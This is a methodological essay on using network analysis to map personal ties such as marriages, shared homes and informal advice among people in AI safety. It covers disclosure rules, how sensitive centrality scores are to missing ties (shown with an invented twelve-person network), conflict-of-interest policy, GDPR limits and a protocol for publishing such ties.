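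For this family, the rules mostly confirm ties that were already public, but a mapmaker can learn more from them about Anthropic's other leaders. Silence is fairly good evidence that no relationship of that kind exists when the law requires disclosure and the company has complied, but it means very little when disclosure is voluntary. If a complete filing lists no other family relationships among the directors and executive officers, a mapmaker can reasonably record that there are none, which is rarely possible with personal ties.

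The filing also records a formal tie between the Amodeis. They and the five other co-founders will be the first members of a company that holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to shareholders. Linking every pair of members gives 21 ties, including one between Dario and Daniela Amodei, who are also siblings, co-founders and fellow directors. To calculate density as defined earlier, a mapmaker should count all the relationships between the two as one tie and store the different kinds as labels.

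### What the rules leave out

Most people in AI safety are neither directors nor executive officers of a listed company, so the rules barely cover them. Two researchers on the same safety team could be married without either rule requiring the company to disclose it. An ordinary employee's marriage appears in filings only if the other spouse holds a senior post or owns a large share of the company. Because filings reveal personal ties mainly near the top of an organisation, a map that relies on filings may make leaders look more closely connected than everyone else.

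Ties between organisations are also easy to miss, although they matter most to arguments about funders and the groups they support. Item 401(d) covers only the leaders of a single company. Item 404(a) can cover ties outside the company, for example if a listed company pays a large sum to a business that a director's husband owns. But under the Code of Federal Regulations, a person whose only connection to the other party is a seat on its board does not count as having an interest in the deal, so a listed AI company does not have to disclose its funding of a nonprofit just because one of its directors sits on the nonprofit's board.

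Reporting rules don't cover every family tie, even within a group of companies. SEC staff describe an officer of a subsidiary whose brother does more than $120,000 of business with the subsidiary. The parent company doesn't have to report this, because the officer holds no post at the parent and owns very few of its shares.

Many AI safety organisations are nonprofits, and many nonprofits in the United States file an annual return, Form 990, on which they report family relationships among their leaders. The form can help a mapmaker find relatives who run the same charity, but it is not designed to record staff members' partners, housemates and friends at other organisations.

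In the invented twelve-person network, suppose that E1, a programme officer at a nonprofit funder, is married to L1, a researcher at a publicly traded AI company. Their marriage is the only direct link from the funders and nonprofits to the AI labs. Neither E1 nor L1 is a director or executive officer, so no securities filing has to mention it. The funder may know about the marriage from its internal list, but a mapmaker working from public documents would not.

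Unpaid advice is even harder to find. Item 404(a) applies only above a certain amount of money, so it doesn't cover free advice. A researcher could talk to a funder every week about which projects deserve support without appearing in a grant database, on a board list or in a company filing. The two advisory ties in the OpenAI case are public only because Open Philanthropy chose to disclose them.

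## How missing personal ties distort the results

A map built from public documents will miss most marriages, shared homes and informal advice, but some of these gaps matter far more than others. We can calculate the exact effect of a single missing tie in the invented twelve-person network. It has four people at funders and nonprofits (E1 to E4), four at AI labs (L1 to L4) and four academics (A1 to A4).

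### One unrecorded marriage

Suppose E2 is married to L3 and no public document mentions it. The map shows 15 ties when there are really 16, so it gives a density of 0.23 instead of 0.24 and a mean degree of 2.5 instead of 2.67. Few readers would care about differences that small, but some of the centrality scores are badly wrong:

| Person | Betweenness without the marriage | Betweenness with it | Eigenvector without it (highest = 1) | Eigenvector with it |
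|---|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | 24 | 9 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| E2 | 0 | 9 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| L1 | 30.5 | 14.5 | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| L2 | 34.5 | 32.5 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| L3 | 2.5 | 14.5 | 0.14 | 0.53 |

On the map without the marriage, E2, E3 and E4 can reach the labs and universities only through E1, so E1 gets full credit for all 3 × 8 = 24 pairs. The marriage adds a second route through E2 and L3. E1 then keeps full credit for only three pairs (L1 with each of E2, E3 and E4) and half credit for twelve more, so its total for these pairs falls from 24 to 3 + 6 = 9. The other nine pairs now have a shorter path that avoids E1.

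E1 drops from third place to joint sixth on betweenness, behind two of the academics, but still shares the top eigenvector score. L2 stays first on betweenness because the academics can still reach people outside their pairs only through L2.

The marriage also makes the network less fragile. Without it, the remaining funders and nonprofits lose all contact with the labs if E1 or L1 leaves. With it, any one of the eight people in those two groups can leave and the rest stay connected. A map that omits the marriage therefore makes E1 look like a gatekeeper, which E1 is not.

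The marriage has these effects because it is a bridging tie, one that joins parts of the network that are otherwise far apart or unconnected. If E1 were married to E2 instead, recording the marriage would not change the density or any centrality score, because it would be redundant with their existing tie as colleagues. The marriage could still matter a great deal to anyone asking whether E1 should approve E2's projects, but these measures depend only on whether two people have a tie, not on how close they are.

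Whether a marriage is redundant or bridging depends on the other ties on the map. In the previous section's example, E1 and L1 were married, and this was the only direct link between the funders and the labs. If a mapmaker misses that tie, and E2 and L3 are not married, the network splits in two. Density falls only from 0.23 to 0.21, but E1's betweenness falls from 24 to 0, and just 34 of the 66 pairs can still reach each other.

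### Five people in one house

Shared homes can change a map more than marriages, because projecting a house of five adds up to ten ties.

Suppose E3, L1, L3, A2 and A4 live together. None of them have recorded ties to each other, so the house adds ten ties to the original 15, and density rises from 0.23 to 0.38. E3's betweenness goes from 0 to 15.8, the highest on the map, while L2's falls from 34.5 to 4.7, the sixth highest.

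If the housemates are E1 to E4 and L1, seven of the ten possible ties among them already exist. Living together adds the other three, which raises density to 0.27. E1's betweenness falls from 24 to 0 because E2, E3 and E4 can now reach L1 directly. The scores for L1 and L2 don't change.

These figures are right only if all five housemates know each other well enough to count. If some barely speak, the map contains false ties, which can distort the results as much as missing ones. If the marriage between E2 and L3 were only a rumour, a mapmaker who included it would give E1 a score of 9 instead of the correct 24.

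### What simulations found

In *On the robustness of centrality measures under conditions of imperfect data*, Borgatti, Carley and Krackhardt (2006) used computer-generated random networks of different sizes and densities to test how errors affect centrality. They introduced four kinds of random error: removing ties, removing nodes, adding ties and adding nodes. Accuracy declined smoothly and predictably as errors increased, and the centrality measures all responded in much the same way. Dense networks held up best against every kind of error except missing ties, which did less harm in sparse networks.

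This suggests that mapmakers could put margins of error around centrality scores, but only if both the network and the errors are random. A random network isn't divided into groups such as funders, labs and universities, so a single tie is less likely to be the only link between large groups.

*Centrality in complex networks under incomplete data* (Shvydun, 2025) tested 16 centrality measures on 113 networks, including terrorist groups, gangs, university employees and computer networks. For each network and each type of error, Shvydun generated 1,000 copies with 1% to 30% of the ties changed. Betweenness and most of its variants were the most fragile measures, while degree was among the most robust. Even with 30% of ties missing, degree rankings had an average correlation of at least 0.78 with the originals.

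Most of these networks had fewer than 100 nodes, and about 44% came from films, with characters tied if they appeared in the same scene, so the exact figures may not apply to a map of AI safety. In a thesis on companies that share directors, Lucchese tested 15 kinds of data fault on six networks and also found that the faults distorted degree far less than betweenness. Lucchese concluded that such networks are still worth studying despite poor data, partly because most faults barely changed which companies clustered together.

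The evidence on eigenvector centrality is less consistent. According to *On the sensitivity of centrality metrics*, an early study by Costenbader and Valente found that eigenvector scores from partial samples stayed close to those from the full network. But Smith and colleagues reported poor results for the similar Bonacich measure. They found that closeness (how near someone is to everyone else) was much less distorted than the Bonacich measure when central people were missing. In their study, missing central people also distorted distances, and the size of the group that stays connected after losing any one member, more than they distorted patterns among three people. The marriage between E2 and L3 also affects the size of that group, doubling it from four to eight.

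Shvydun also compared ways of choosing which ties to add. Adding them at random disrupted the rankings most, while adding them mainly between people with many shared contacts was among the least disruptive methods. This is somewhat reassuring, because friends and couples often have mutual acquaintances, so many personal ties will be redundant or nearly so.

But the second method can't add a tie between two people with no contacts in common. E2 and L3 have none on the map, so it could not have added the tie for their marriage. The simulation therefore leaves out the personal ties most likely to change the results.

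### Estimating the error from missing people

Smith and Moody, who ran the experiments on twelve real networks, published tables that researchers can use to estimate the error in their own data. The tutorial *Missing Network Data* applies these tables to friendships among 72 women in a sorority, as if 14 of them had not answered the survey. For small networks like this, the tables suggest that a researcher can lack data from 20–25% of the members and still keep the error in closeness below about 25%.

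In the complete sorority data, average closeness was 0.15. Dropping the 14 women reduced it to 0.11, an error of about 27%. The tutorial then put back the missing women whom others had named as friends. Average closeness was 0.157, close to the true value, when these friendships were all assumed to be mutual. It was 0.089 when none were assumed to be mutual, a larger error than leaving the women out had produced.

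Marriages and shared homes are always mutual, so a mapmaker needs only one of the two people to mention them. Friendship and advice are less certain to be mutual, since one person may name an adviser who barely remembers the conversation. The tutorial's method also depends on someone naming the missing person, so it can't restore a marriage that neither partner mentions.

### Why some ties are more likely to be found

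Most of these simulations removed ties or people at random, but whether a personal tie is missing depends on who the people are, how willing they are to talk and who is looking into them.

Journalists write about the partners of chief executives more often than those of junior researchers, so well-known people are likely to look more sociable than obscure ones on a map of AI safety, even if both groups have the same number of friends. Studies of animal groups have a similar problem. *Constructing, conducting and interpreting animal social network analysis* points out that observers may find brightly coloured or more active animals more easily and so record them more often. Lucchese notes that data on larger companies also tend to be more complete and accurate.

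Willingness to disclose has a similar effect. Suppose 20 people each have four personal ties within the group, and six of them publish all of theirs. Those six will appear with four ties each, while the other 14 will appear only with their ties to the six, a little over one each on average. A reader could easily conclude that the six were at the centre of a clique, even though everyone had the same number of ties. Similarly, a funder that never published anything like Open Philanthropy's 2017 disclosure would appear to have no personal ties to its grantees.

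Comparisons between groups can be even more misleading. Suppose two groups each have 20 members with 40 personal ties among them, a density of 0.21. Reporters have looked closely at the first group, and the personal ties of half its members are public. In the second, the ties of only two members are public. One person's disclosure is enough to reveal a tie, so if disclosure is unrelated to who knows whom, a mapmaker will find about 30 ties in the first group and 8 in the second. The recorded densities are 0.16 and 0.04, which makes the first group look four times as dense.

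If both people always decide together whether to make a tie public, as couples probably often do, the mapmaker will find 20 ties in the first group and four in the second. The first group will then look five times as dense.

Uneven scrutiny can make AI safety look unusually close-knit. Reporters and critics have spent years looking into who in the field dates, lives with or advises whom, but few people have done the same for researchers who design computer chips. If a map shows more couples in AI safety, the difference reflects both the field and the attention it receives, and the two are hard to separate. The same problem would arise if defenders of the field compared the friendships of well-known opponents of AI regulation with those of a little-studied group of safety researchers.

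Attention also spreads along ties. A reporter who profiles one researcher may learn about that person's housemates, then their partners. Salehzadeh-Yazdi and Hütt (2025), in *Assessing the impact of sampling bias on node centralities*, simulated a similar pattern in biology, where research on one protein often leads scientists to study the proteins it interacts with. They used six methods to remove between 10% and 90% of the ties from computer-generated networks and yeast data, and compared the centrality rankings before and after.

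Two methods of removing ties distorted the results most. One chose ties according to how likely a chain of investigation was to reach them. The other gave each node a random value, unrelated to its position in the network, that affected whether its ties were removed. In a human network, that value could represent how private someone is. Removing ties mainly from nodes that had few distorted the results least.

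People, unlike proteins, can decide whether to talk to reporters, and Salehzadeh-Yazdi and Hütt say that social networks still need separate tests. But the results suggest that knowing what share of ties is missing isn't enough to judge how accurate a map is. Two maps that each miss 30% of their ties can have very different errors, depending on how the mapmakers found the rest.

### Social ties on company boards

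Research on company boards gives some idea of how counting informal ties can change results. A board is conventionally considered independent if most of its directors have no financial or family ties to the chief executive or the company. Hwang and Kim (2009), in *It pays to have friends*, added a test for social ties when they examined Fortune 100 companies from 1996 to 2005.

The researchers checked whether a director and chief executive had a university, military service, region of origin, academic discipline or industry in common. Sharing a university counted only if the two were born within three years of each other. The researchers classed a director with two or more of these ties as socially dependent (Tung 2011, *The Puzzle of Independent Directors*).

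Under the conventional test, 87% of boards were independent. Adding the social test cut the figure to 62%. The healthcare company Cardinal Health had 13 directors in 2000. Ten were conventionally independent, but only five of those were also socially independent, too few for a majority. One of the directors who failed the social test came from the chief executive's home town, had gone to the same university, and had given the chief executive's son a job.

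The difference seemed to affect pay decisions. Boards that passed both tests paid chief executives $3.3 million a year less on average, in a sample where average pay was $12.8 million. Conventional independence alone made no significant difference. Hwang and Kim also found that the extra pay they attributed to social ties was associated with worse company performance afterwards. That is hard to explain if the pay was higher only because complicated companies pay more and also need directors who work well with the chief executive. Tung's main reservation is that Hwang and Kim did not control for some other known influences on pay, such as whether the chief executive was already in post when the head of the pay committee joined the board.

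Hwang and Kim's findings are a reason for caution about calling an AI evaluator independent just because it has no financial or family ties to the companies it tests. Their figures don't apply to AI safety, because they inferred social ties from shared backgrounds and did not check whether anyone was friends. Under their rule, two people who both studied computer science and worked in the AI industry would already share two of the five characteristics, so a map of the AI safety community would link thousands of people who have never met.

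Other evidence suggests that recorded ties can sometimes matter more than personal ones. Cai, Nguyen and Walkling, in *Director Appointments*, studied 9,923 appointments between 2003 and 2014. People with professional ties to the existing board made up 13% of potential candidates but received 69% of the appointments. Educational and social ties had little effect. If hiring in AI safety works similarly, a map of past jobs and shared boards could explain much of who gets appointed, even without friendships. It would be less useful for judging how strictly people supervise their friends after they are hired.

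### Marriage and business in Florence

The Florentine families mentioned at the start are a rare case where researchers could compare personal and business ties directly. Padgett and Ansell (1993), in *Robust Action and the Rise of the Medici, 1400-1434*, used a historian's account of the city's political factions to record marriages, business dealings, loans, patronage and friendships. Their network covers 92 of the 215 families in the political elite.

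Within their own party, the Medici had both marriage and business ties with just one family. Two large groups of their supporters were linked to them almost entirely by marriage, and others only by business or loans.

By contrast, two groups of oligarchs, the leading families on the other side, had married into 40% and 38% of the families they did business with. Many of their marriages linked families that also did business together, so leaving marriages off the map would have distorted their side of it less than the Medici side.

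The Medici's marriages and business ties also gave them a position no rival had. Their supporters had few ties to one another and depended on the Medici to reach the rest of the elite. Of the families that depended on the Medici in this way, 93% joined their party. Padgett and Ansell measured how concentrated betweenness was in a few families, with higher scores meaning more concentration. For marriage ties, the score was 0.362 among the Medici's supporters and 0.184 among the oligarchs. For economic ties, the scores were 0.429 and 0.198.

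The oligarchs had more ties among themselves than the Medici's supporters did, but this didn't help them act together. When their leader called on supporters to seize the government, only some turned up, and several drifted away after talking to one another. The Medici's supporters quickly assembled to defend the government. Finding more marriages in AI safety would raise the network's density, but would not by itself show that its members could coordinate better.

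The Medici are a poor model for AI safety. The heads of Florentine families arranged marriages partly as political alliances, and each node in the network was a whole clan. A marriage between a funder's employee and a lab researcher is presumably not an alliance between their employers. Padgett and Ansell also acknowledge that their 92 families were more active in the factions than the elite as a whole, so neutral families are underrepresented.

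## Collecting data on personal ties within the limits of privacy

Mapping personal ties in AI safety requires information about living people, many of whom would rather keep their relationships private. Padgett and Ansell did not face this constraint when they studied Florentine marriages, because the couples had died centuries earlier. The table compares five ways to collect data on personal ties among living people.

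| Method | Cost | Typical error | Effect of non-response or silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential survey about people's own contacts | About 15 minutes per person for 130 names | People forget contacts and hold back sensitive ones | A tie disappears only if neither person reports it |
| Asking members about other people's ties | Very high in large groups | Informants guess and repeat gossip | Mild, because colleagues can fill the gaps |
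| Disclosures that people publish themselves | Little money but a lot of searching | Few false ties, many missing ones | Silence looks like having no ties |
| Press reports | Cheap to find, slow to check | Articles repeat one another's mistakes | Obscure people seem to have no ties |
| Proxies such as overlapping employment | Cheap and easy to automate | Many false ties | Anyone without a public CV drops out |

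### Asking people about their own contacts

A survey can give people a list of names to mark or ask them to recall names. Monge and Contractor's *Communication Networks* cites an estimate that a list of 130 names takes about 15 minutes, and advice never to list more than 200. At that pace, a list of the roughly 1,100 people in the September 2025 count of the field would take each person about two hours. A survey of the whole field would have to ask people to recall names or give each person a shorter list, such as people at their own organisation and its funders.

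Asking only for someone's three closest contacts is quicker, but it misses the weaker ties that often bring in news from elsewhere. The question can also be too narrow or too broad. In a study of five Colombian villages, most people had never discussed the two topics the researchers asked about, so there was hardly any network to map. A question as broad as "Who do you talk to about AI?" would produce too many ties.

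People are also bad at remembering whom they talk to. In a series of studies, the anthropologist Russell Bernard and colleagues compared people's answers with records of their actual contacts. For example, they recorded the conversations of 44 amateur radio operators for 27 days, and had an observer walk through an office every 15 minutes. Bernard, Killworth and Sailer concluded in *Informant Accuracy In Social Network Data V* that what people say about their communications "bears no resemblance to their behavior". They also could not predict which contacts a person would forget or wrongly claim, which makes the errors hard to correct.

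Other researchers thought this went too far. Romney and Faust reanalysed data from one of the studies and found that the reported and observed patterns were significantly similar. Monge and Contractor note that Bernard's group tested whether reports matched behaviour perfectly, while Romney and Faust tested whether they matched better than chance. Both results can be true if people forget individual conversations but know roughly who belongs with whom. *The Problem of Informant Accuracy* (Bernard, Killworth and colleagues, 1984) raises a similar issue with the example of a woman who says she drives 6 miles to work when the distance is 5.3. Whether her answer is close enough depends on what the researcher wants to know.

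When a survey misses a current marriage, the couple probably withheld it rather than forgot it. Poor recall is a bigger problem for informal advice. People who receive a lot of communication tend to underestimate their contact with any one person, while people who receive little tend to overestimate it. A well-known safety researcher may forget a conversation that a student remembers as mentoring. Researchers should therefore ask both people and record whether one or both reported the tie.

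People also under-report sensitive contacts. One study found that office workers often left out personal phone calls even when their employer allowed such calls. Promising confidentiality helps, but the mapmaker then has to protect the answers, for instance by storing names separately.

As in Kossinets's simulations, non-response does fairly little damage when either person can report a tie. Couples are an exception if they decide together whether to reply, because a survey that half the members ignore then misses half the marriages.

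### Asking people about others' ties

David Krackhardt's method, called cognitive social structures, asks each member of a group about the ties between every pair of people in it. In the invented twelve-person network, each person would answer for 66 pairs, 55 of which do not include them, and the mapmaker would collect 792 answers. In a group of 100, each person would have to answer for 4,950 pairs, so the method is practical only for small groups, such as the heads of 15 organisations, who would each answer for 105.

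The mapmaker also needs a rule for combining the answers, such as recording a tie when both people concerned report it, or when most informants do. If E2 and L3 have married secretly but admit it in the survey, only the first rule records their marriage. If they are not married but everyone else believes a rumour that they are, only the second rule records a marriage.

In friendship and advice data from four organisations, separate random groups of informants agreed with each other much more than chance would explain. Informants were more accurate about their own ties than about other people's, and they described the network's general shape more accurately than its details. They were better at recognising a tight core with a looser edge than a split into two camps. The method could therefore help test whether AI safety has an inner circle, but it would provide weaker evidence that a particular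 researcher advises a particular funder.

A network survey loses less information to non-response than an ordinary survey does, because colleagues can describe the ties of someone who ignored it. But that person may have ignored it on purpose. It seems acceptable to me to ask colleagues who gives useful research advice, but not to ask them about other people's sexual relationships.

### Disclosures, press reports and proxies

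People rarely lie about whom they are married to or live with, so a disclosure is good evidence that the tie exists. But disclosure is uneven and can decline, as it did when Open Philanthropy stopped publishing most of its staff's relationships with grantees.

Journalists can find ties that an institution has not announced, as Mathews and Goldman did with Karnofsky's job at Anthropic. The company confirmed it, which makes their article much stronger evidence than one that cites only unnamed acquaintances. Monge and Contractor suggest checking archival data against another source, such as a second newspaper, but this is useful only if the second newspaper did its own reporting.

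Proxies for personal ties, such as overlapping employment, are the cheapest method and the easiest to misuse. Suppose 200 people work at an AI company at the same time, and each knows 20 colleagues well. There are 2,000 real ties, but a map that joins everyone whose employment overlapped would show 19,900, about 90% of them false. The same rule applied to a team of six would produce 15 ties, most of them probably real. Many online CVs also give only years, so someone who left in January 2024 would appear to have overlapped with someone who arrived that December.

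Data on overlapping employment misses marriages between people who never worked together. A mapmaker should label ties inferred from this data "possible contact" and keep them out of any count of friendships.

### Defining a tie so that two coders agree

Two people who code the same evidence should record the same ties, but "friend" is too vague for that. *LTFF Conflict of Interest Policy*, a draft from the Long-Term Future Fund, defines relationships more precisely. It sets out when a fund member's relationship with an applicant should keep them from voting on the grant (recusal) and when the fund should disclose the relationship.

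| Relationship to the applicant | Draft rule |
|---|---|
| Romantic or sexual partner, now or within the past year | Grounds for recusal |
| Close family | Grounds for recusal |
| Substantial past relationship that ended over a year ago | Publish if the member votes and the fund makes the grant |
| Housemate | Publish if the member votes and the fund makes the grant |
| Close friend, seen for about four hours a month over the past year | Disclose, no recusal |
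| Collaborator on a project with at least $10,000 at stake or over 50 hours of work | Disclose, no recusal |
| Other friend | Neither |

As a guide, a "substantial" relationship meant one that lasted more than three dates or more than two weeks. The four hours had to be spent one to one or in small groups, so sitting in the same lecture hall would not count.

These rules still leave some decisions to coders. Four hours a month adds up to 48 hours a year, and two people who spend seven hours a day together at one week-long retreat reach 49, so they would count as close friends even if they never met again. A mapmaker interested in regular contact could also require pairs to have met in at least nine of the twelve months.

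The draft treats 50 hours of collaboration as an example of close friendship. Many pairs of co-authors spend longer than that on a paper, so a map that used this rule would record much of the co-authorship network as friendships. It is better to record collaboration as a separate kind of tie. The coding rule should also specify whether the 50 hours are per person or combined, which is unclear in the draft.

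The drafter, who had lived in houses of 18 or more people and barely spoken to many of them, suggested counting housemates as tied only in houses of up to about seven residents. If every pair of housemates counts as a tie, a house of 18 produces 153 ties and a house of seven produces 21. For larger houses, a mapmaker could record a tie only when the housemates also meet the friendship threshold.

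Outsiders rarely know how many hours two people spend together, so the thresholds work best in a survey, where people can apply them to their own relationships. Someone coding public documents needs an "unclear" option, or they will have to guess.

To check agreement, two coders should work separately on the same evidence and then compare the ties they found. Overall agreement can be misleading because most pairs have no tie. Suppose each coder records four friendships among the 66 pairs in the invented network, but only two are the same. They agree on 62 pairs, or 94%, but on only two of the six friendships that either coder found. The mapmaker should report both figures.

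### The argument over recusal and disclosure

The Long-Term Future Fund's draft drew 63 comments. One reader found it too lax and wanted recusal for close friends and active collaborators, and disclosure for ordinary friends. Another doubted that anyone could vote fairly on a housemate, a close friend, a partner's boss or someone they had dated two years earlier. A third replied that chief executives regularly make sensible decisions about close colleagues, including whether to fire them.

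The drafter objected to recusal mainly because it would discard the best-informed judgement. Usually only one or two fund members knew enough about a project to assess it, and they were also the most likely to know the applicant. The members worked part-time and could spend at most an hour together on each grant, so if the expert withdrew, the others would either reject a good project or take the expert's word for it. The drafter also worried that strict rules would punish grantmakers for getting to know promising projects.

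Critics replied that a recused member could still pass on information while the others voted. One critic added that the policy would achieve nothing if the others deferred to that member. This critic wanted the other members to research the application themselves, partly to avoid favouring people already in the community. The drafter preferred to keep the conflicted member's vote, look for outside references and tell donors about the relationship.

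Several readers objected to publishing past relationships, especially ones that had lasted only two weeks. They warned that disclosure could damage reputations, discourage people from applying and pressure others into revealing things they would later regret. But one reader argued that the fund owed the public more openness than Open Philanthropy did, because Open Philanthropy mainly advised a few donors who could ask for private details, while the fund's donors had to rely on what the fund published.

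Some readers proposed that an outside board review difficult cases privately. Another reader described a similar system in the Australian public service, where staff report possible conflicts to a senior manager, who decides what to do and keeps a non-public record. The drafter feared that a board would have even less time than the fund and would make it less clear who was responsible.

I think the private record is the best of these options for old relationships, because someone can check it after a complaint without making it public. It gives little help to donors who want to judge the fund themselves, so the fund would still need to publish yearly totals like those suggested earlier for Open Philanthropy.

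Under the draft, the fund would not publish recusals or the reasons for them. A map based on the public record could therefore omit an applicant's current partner but include someone who had dated the applicant two years earlier. Stricter recusal rules would protect more people's privacy but hide more ties. EA Funds, which runs the Long-Term Future Fund, later used an internal policy that made recusal the default. It did not require publication, and fund members did not have to say what kind of relationship they had.

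### What European law protects

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing data about a person's sex life or sexual orientation unless an exception applies. Putting such data on a website counts as processing. The prohibition also covers data revealing political opinions and philosophical beliefs, so it could arguably apply to labelling someone an effective altruist on a map.

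The most relevant judgment is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), case C-184/20. Lithuanian law required the heads of bodies that received public money to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published most of each declaration online. The declarations named spouses, partners, and relatives or acquaintances who might create a conflict of interest. The director of an environmental organisation refused to file one, partly because publication would invade his privacy and that of the people he would have to name.

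The Court accepted preventing corruption as a legitimate aim and agreed that publishing declared interests could help. But it held that EU law did not allow the commission to publish the names of partners, relatives and acquaintances in these declarations. It thought the public could learn enough from a general reference to "a spouse" or "a partner", together with that person's relevant interests. The commission's lack of staff to check the declarations privately did not justify publishing them.

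The Court also ruled that a partner's name can indirectly reveal someone's sexual orientation and so falls under the stricter protection. Inside Privacy's *Special Category Data by Inference* treats this as the more controversial part of the judgment. The reasoning seems to cover any couple, whatever their orientation, so a map that names two people and labels their tie "married" raises the same issue.

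Two of the Court's other points apply to network maps. Combining separate facts makes the intrusion worse because together they give a detailed picture of someone's private life, and network maps combine facts by design. The case for publication also depends on a person's rank and control over public money, so it is stronger for a senior decision-maker than for that person's partner.

The Court of Justice of the European Union was judging a law that forced people to publish, not the work of a researcher or journalist. The GDPR, as adopted in 2016, contains several exceptions that might help a mapmaker:

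- Article 9 allows processing with the person's explicit consent.
- It also covers data that people have "manifestly made public" about themselves. One spouse's announcement does not clearly cover the other.
- Scientific research can qualify if EU or national law provides for it and the researcher follows safeguards, such as using codes in place of names where possible.
- Article 85 tells member states to reconcile data protection with freedom of expression, including journalism and academic writing. The resulting exemptions differ between countries.

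Calling a project research or journalism is therefore not enough. A mapmaker should check the law in each country involved before collecting names. Britain has its own version of the GDPR, and its courts do not have to follow this 2022 judgment.

Removing names may not protect people either. Suppose E2 and L3 are married, and a mapmaker publishes the twelve-person network without names but still shows each person's group and the kind of each tie. Anyone who knows the 15 recorded ties can identify L3, the only lab employee with a recorded tie to L2 and none to a funder or nonprofit. They can narrow the spouse to E2, E3 or E4, who have identical positions in the recorded network. A reader who also knows that E3 and E4 are single can identify E2 as the spouse.

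Centrality scores can reveal even more. If the mapmaker includes the marriage when calculating betweenness and publishes scores of 9 for E2 and 14.5 for L3, a reader can test every possible extra tie and find that only one between E2 and L3 produces those scores.

### A protocol for collecting and publishing personal ties

1. **Get consent or rely on prior publication.** Name a tie only if both people agree, or if they or their institution have already made it public. If each person agrees 70% of the time, independently of the other, the mapmaker can name only 49% of the ties. Accept the loss, and never treat a refusal as evidence of a tie.
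2. **Name only people with public roles.** These include directors, senior executives and people who decide on grants. The tie should also bear on the role, as Karnofsky's marriage did on his work in grantmaking. Do not name a junior employee because of whom they married, and never publish home addresses.
3. **Grade the evidence.** Give the highest grade to a legal filing or a statement by both people, the next to a statement by one of them or their institution, and a lower one to a press report without such confirmation. Proxies and other people's accounts come last. Name ties only from the top two grades, and delete rumours.
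4. **Date each tie.** Record when it began, when it ended and when a source last confirmed it. If the end date is unknown, write "unknown", because an engagement announced in 2017 does not show that the couple are together in 2026.
5. **Report confidential ties as totals.** Publish how many ties cross between groups, and withhold any total below five. Do not publish individual centrality scores that include confidential ties.
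6. **Let people correct the record.** Show everyone named their entry at least two weeks before publication, and give them a way to report errors afterwards. When someone proves that a tie is false, remove it, recalculate the results and say that they have changed without repeating the false claim.

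## Testing a map and wording its conclusions

A single wrong or missing tie can change who looks central, so mapmakers should check which findings depend on uncertain choices before publishing. A sensitivity analysis does this by recomputing a result under other reasonable choices.

1. State each claim first, and say what would make it false. "E1 is a key broker" could mean that E1 has one of the three highest betweenness scores.
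2. Recompute the result under nested boundaries. For example, start with safety nonprofits, then add company safety teams, then academics.
3. Drop one population at a time. Losses like this usually do less harm than scattered ones, as Martin found, so a ranking that fails this test is probably fragile.
4. Compute the result for each kind of tie before merging them. If a group looks close-knit only when past employers count as ties, the finding is about careers, not friendships.
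5. Add simulated missing ties at several rates, such as 5%, 10%, 20% and 30% of the recorded number. Place them at random in one set of runs and mostly between separate groups in another.
6. Report the range of ranks each person receives, not a single score.
7. Apply the same rules to a comparison field, using samples of the same size.

### Simulating ties that nobody recorded

Criminologists often study networks whose members hide their contacts. In *The Game is the Game*, Catlin, Berlusconi and Lloyd (2025) studied 128 people in an Italian drug investigation, with 280 recorded ties. They kept every recorded tie and gave each possible unrecorded tie a probability of existing. This probability could differ between the 65% of people under police surveillance and the rest, whose contacts the police were more likely to have missed. Rankings based on the whole two years stayed fairly stable until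 about 20% of the network had changed.

A mapmaker in AI safety could similarly set one rate for people whom reporters have covered closely and a higher one for everyone else. The rate needs careful wording, because most pairs in a sparse network have no tie. In the Italian network, a 1% chance of a missing tie for each of the 7,848 unrecorded pairs would add about 78 ties, or 28% of the recorded number.

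Catlin and colleagues also found that pooling two years of data hid changes over time. Of the ten people who ranked highest overall, only six stayed important throughout. Three faded and one rose after the arrest of a major trafficker. A map that covers ten years of AI safety could easily present someone who left the field as one of its current leaders.

### Estimating robustness from the observed network

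A mapmaker never sees the complete network, so they can't check the observed ranking against the true one. Martin and Niemeyer (2019), in *Influence of measurement errors on networks*, suggest introducing the same kind of error into the observed network again. If about 10% of ties are probably missing, the mapmaker deletes another 10% at random, ranks everyone again and compares the new ranking with the old one. The average agreement over many repetitions estimates how robust the observed ranking is.

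The method relies on a pattern in earlier experiments, in which deleting 20% of ties did about twice as much damage as deleting 10%. Deleting the second 10% therefore does roughly as much damage as deleting the first, and the mapmaker can measure the damage from the second.

Martin and Niemeyer measure agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. If no two people have the same score, a tau of 0.8 means that a randomly chosen pair has a 90% chance of being in the same order in both rankings.

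They tested the method on random networks and four real ones, treating each as complete and then removing data from it twice. When 10% of the data was missing, the estimates for the real networks were often within 0.03 of the true value on average. At 30%, the method still worked for degree but became less reliable for some other measures, especially eigenvector centrality in small or sparse networks. In a network of 62 dolphins, 12 animals accounted for more than half of the total eigenvector centrality, so the result depended heavily on how many of those 12 happened to be deleted.

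Martin and Niemeyer therefore recommend also reporting how much the agreement varies between repetitions. If its standard deviation is above 0.15, they advise against relying on the estimate.

Deleting recorded ties can't reveal a route that nobody recorded, and this weakness matters for personal ties. In the twelve-person network, deleting each of the 15 recorded ties in turn leaves E1 among the top three for betweenness in 13 cases. E1's position looks secure in this test, but less secure when ties are added.

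### The twelve-person results

The table shows tests of three claims. "Most tightly knit" means the highest density within the group, "key broker" means among the top three for betweenness, and "main link" means the highest betweenness. The nonprofit group is E1 to E4, who work for funders and nonprofits. The last test adds a tie between each of the 51 pairs without a recorded one, in turn.

| Test | "The nonprofit group is the most tightly knit" | "E1 is a key broker" | "L2 is the main link" |
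|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone included | Yes | Yes, third | Yes, first |
| Academics dropped | Yes | Yes, second | No, joint third |
| Lab staff dropped | Yes | No, scores zero | Not on the map |
| Nonprofit group dropped | Not on the map | Not on the map | Yes, first |
| Marriage of E2 and L3 added | Yes | No, joint sixth | Yes, first |
| Each possible missing tie added | Yes in all 51 cases | Yes in 36 | Yes in 38, and joint first in one |

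The first claim holds for every boundary that includes the group. All four members already have ties to one another, so finding missing ties could at most raise another group to the same density. False ties are a bigger threat, because if two of the group's six ties were wrong, its density would fall to 0.67, the same as the lab group's. The kinds of tie therefore need separate checks, because if all six came from one board list, the claim would depend on a single document.

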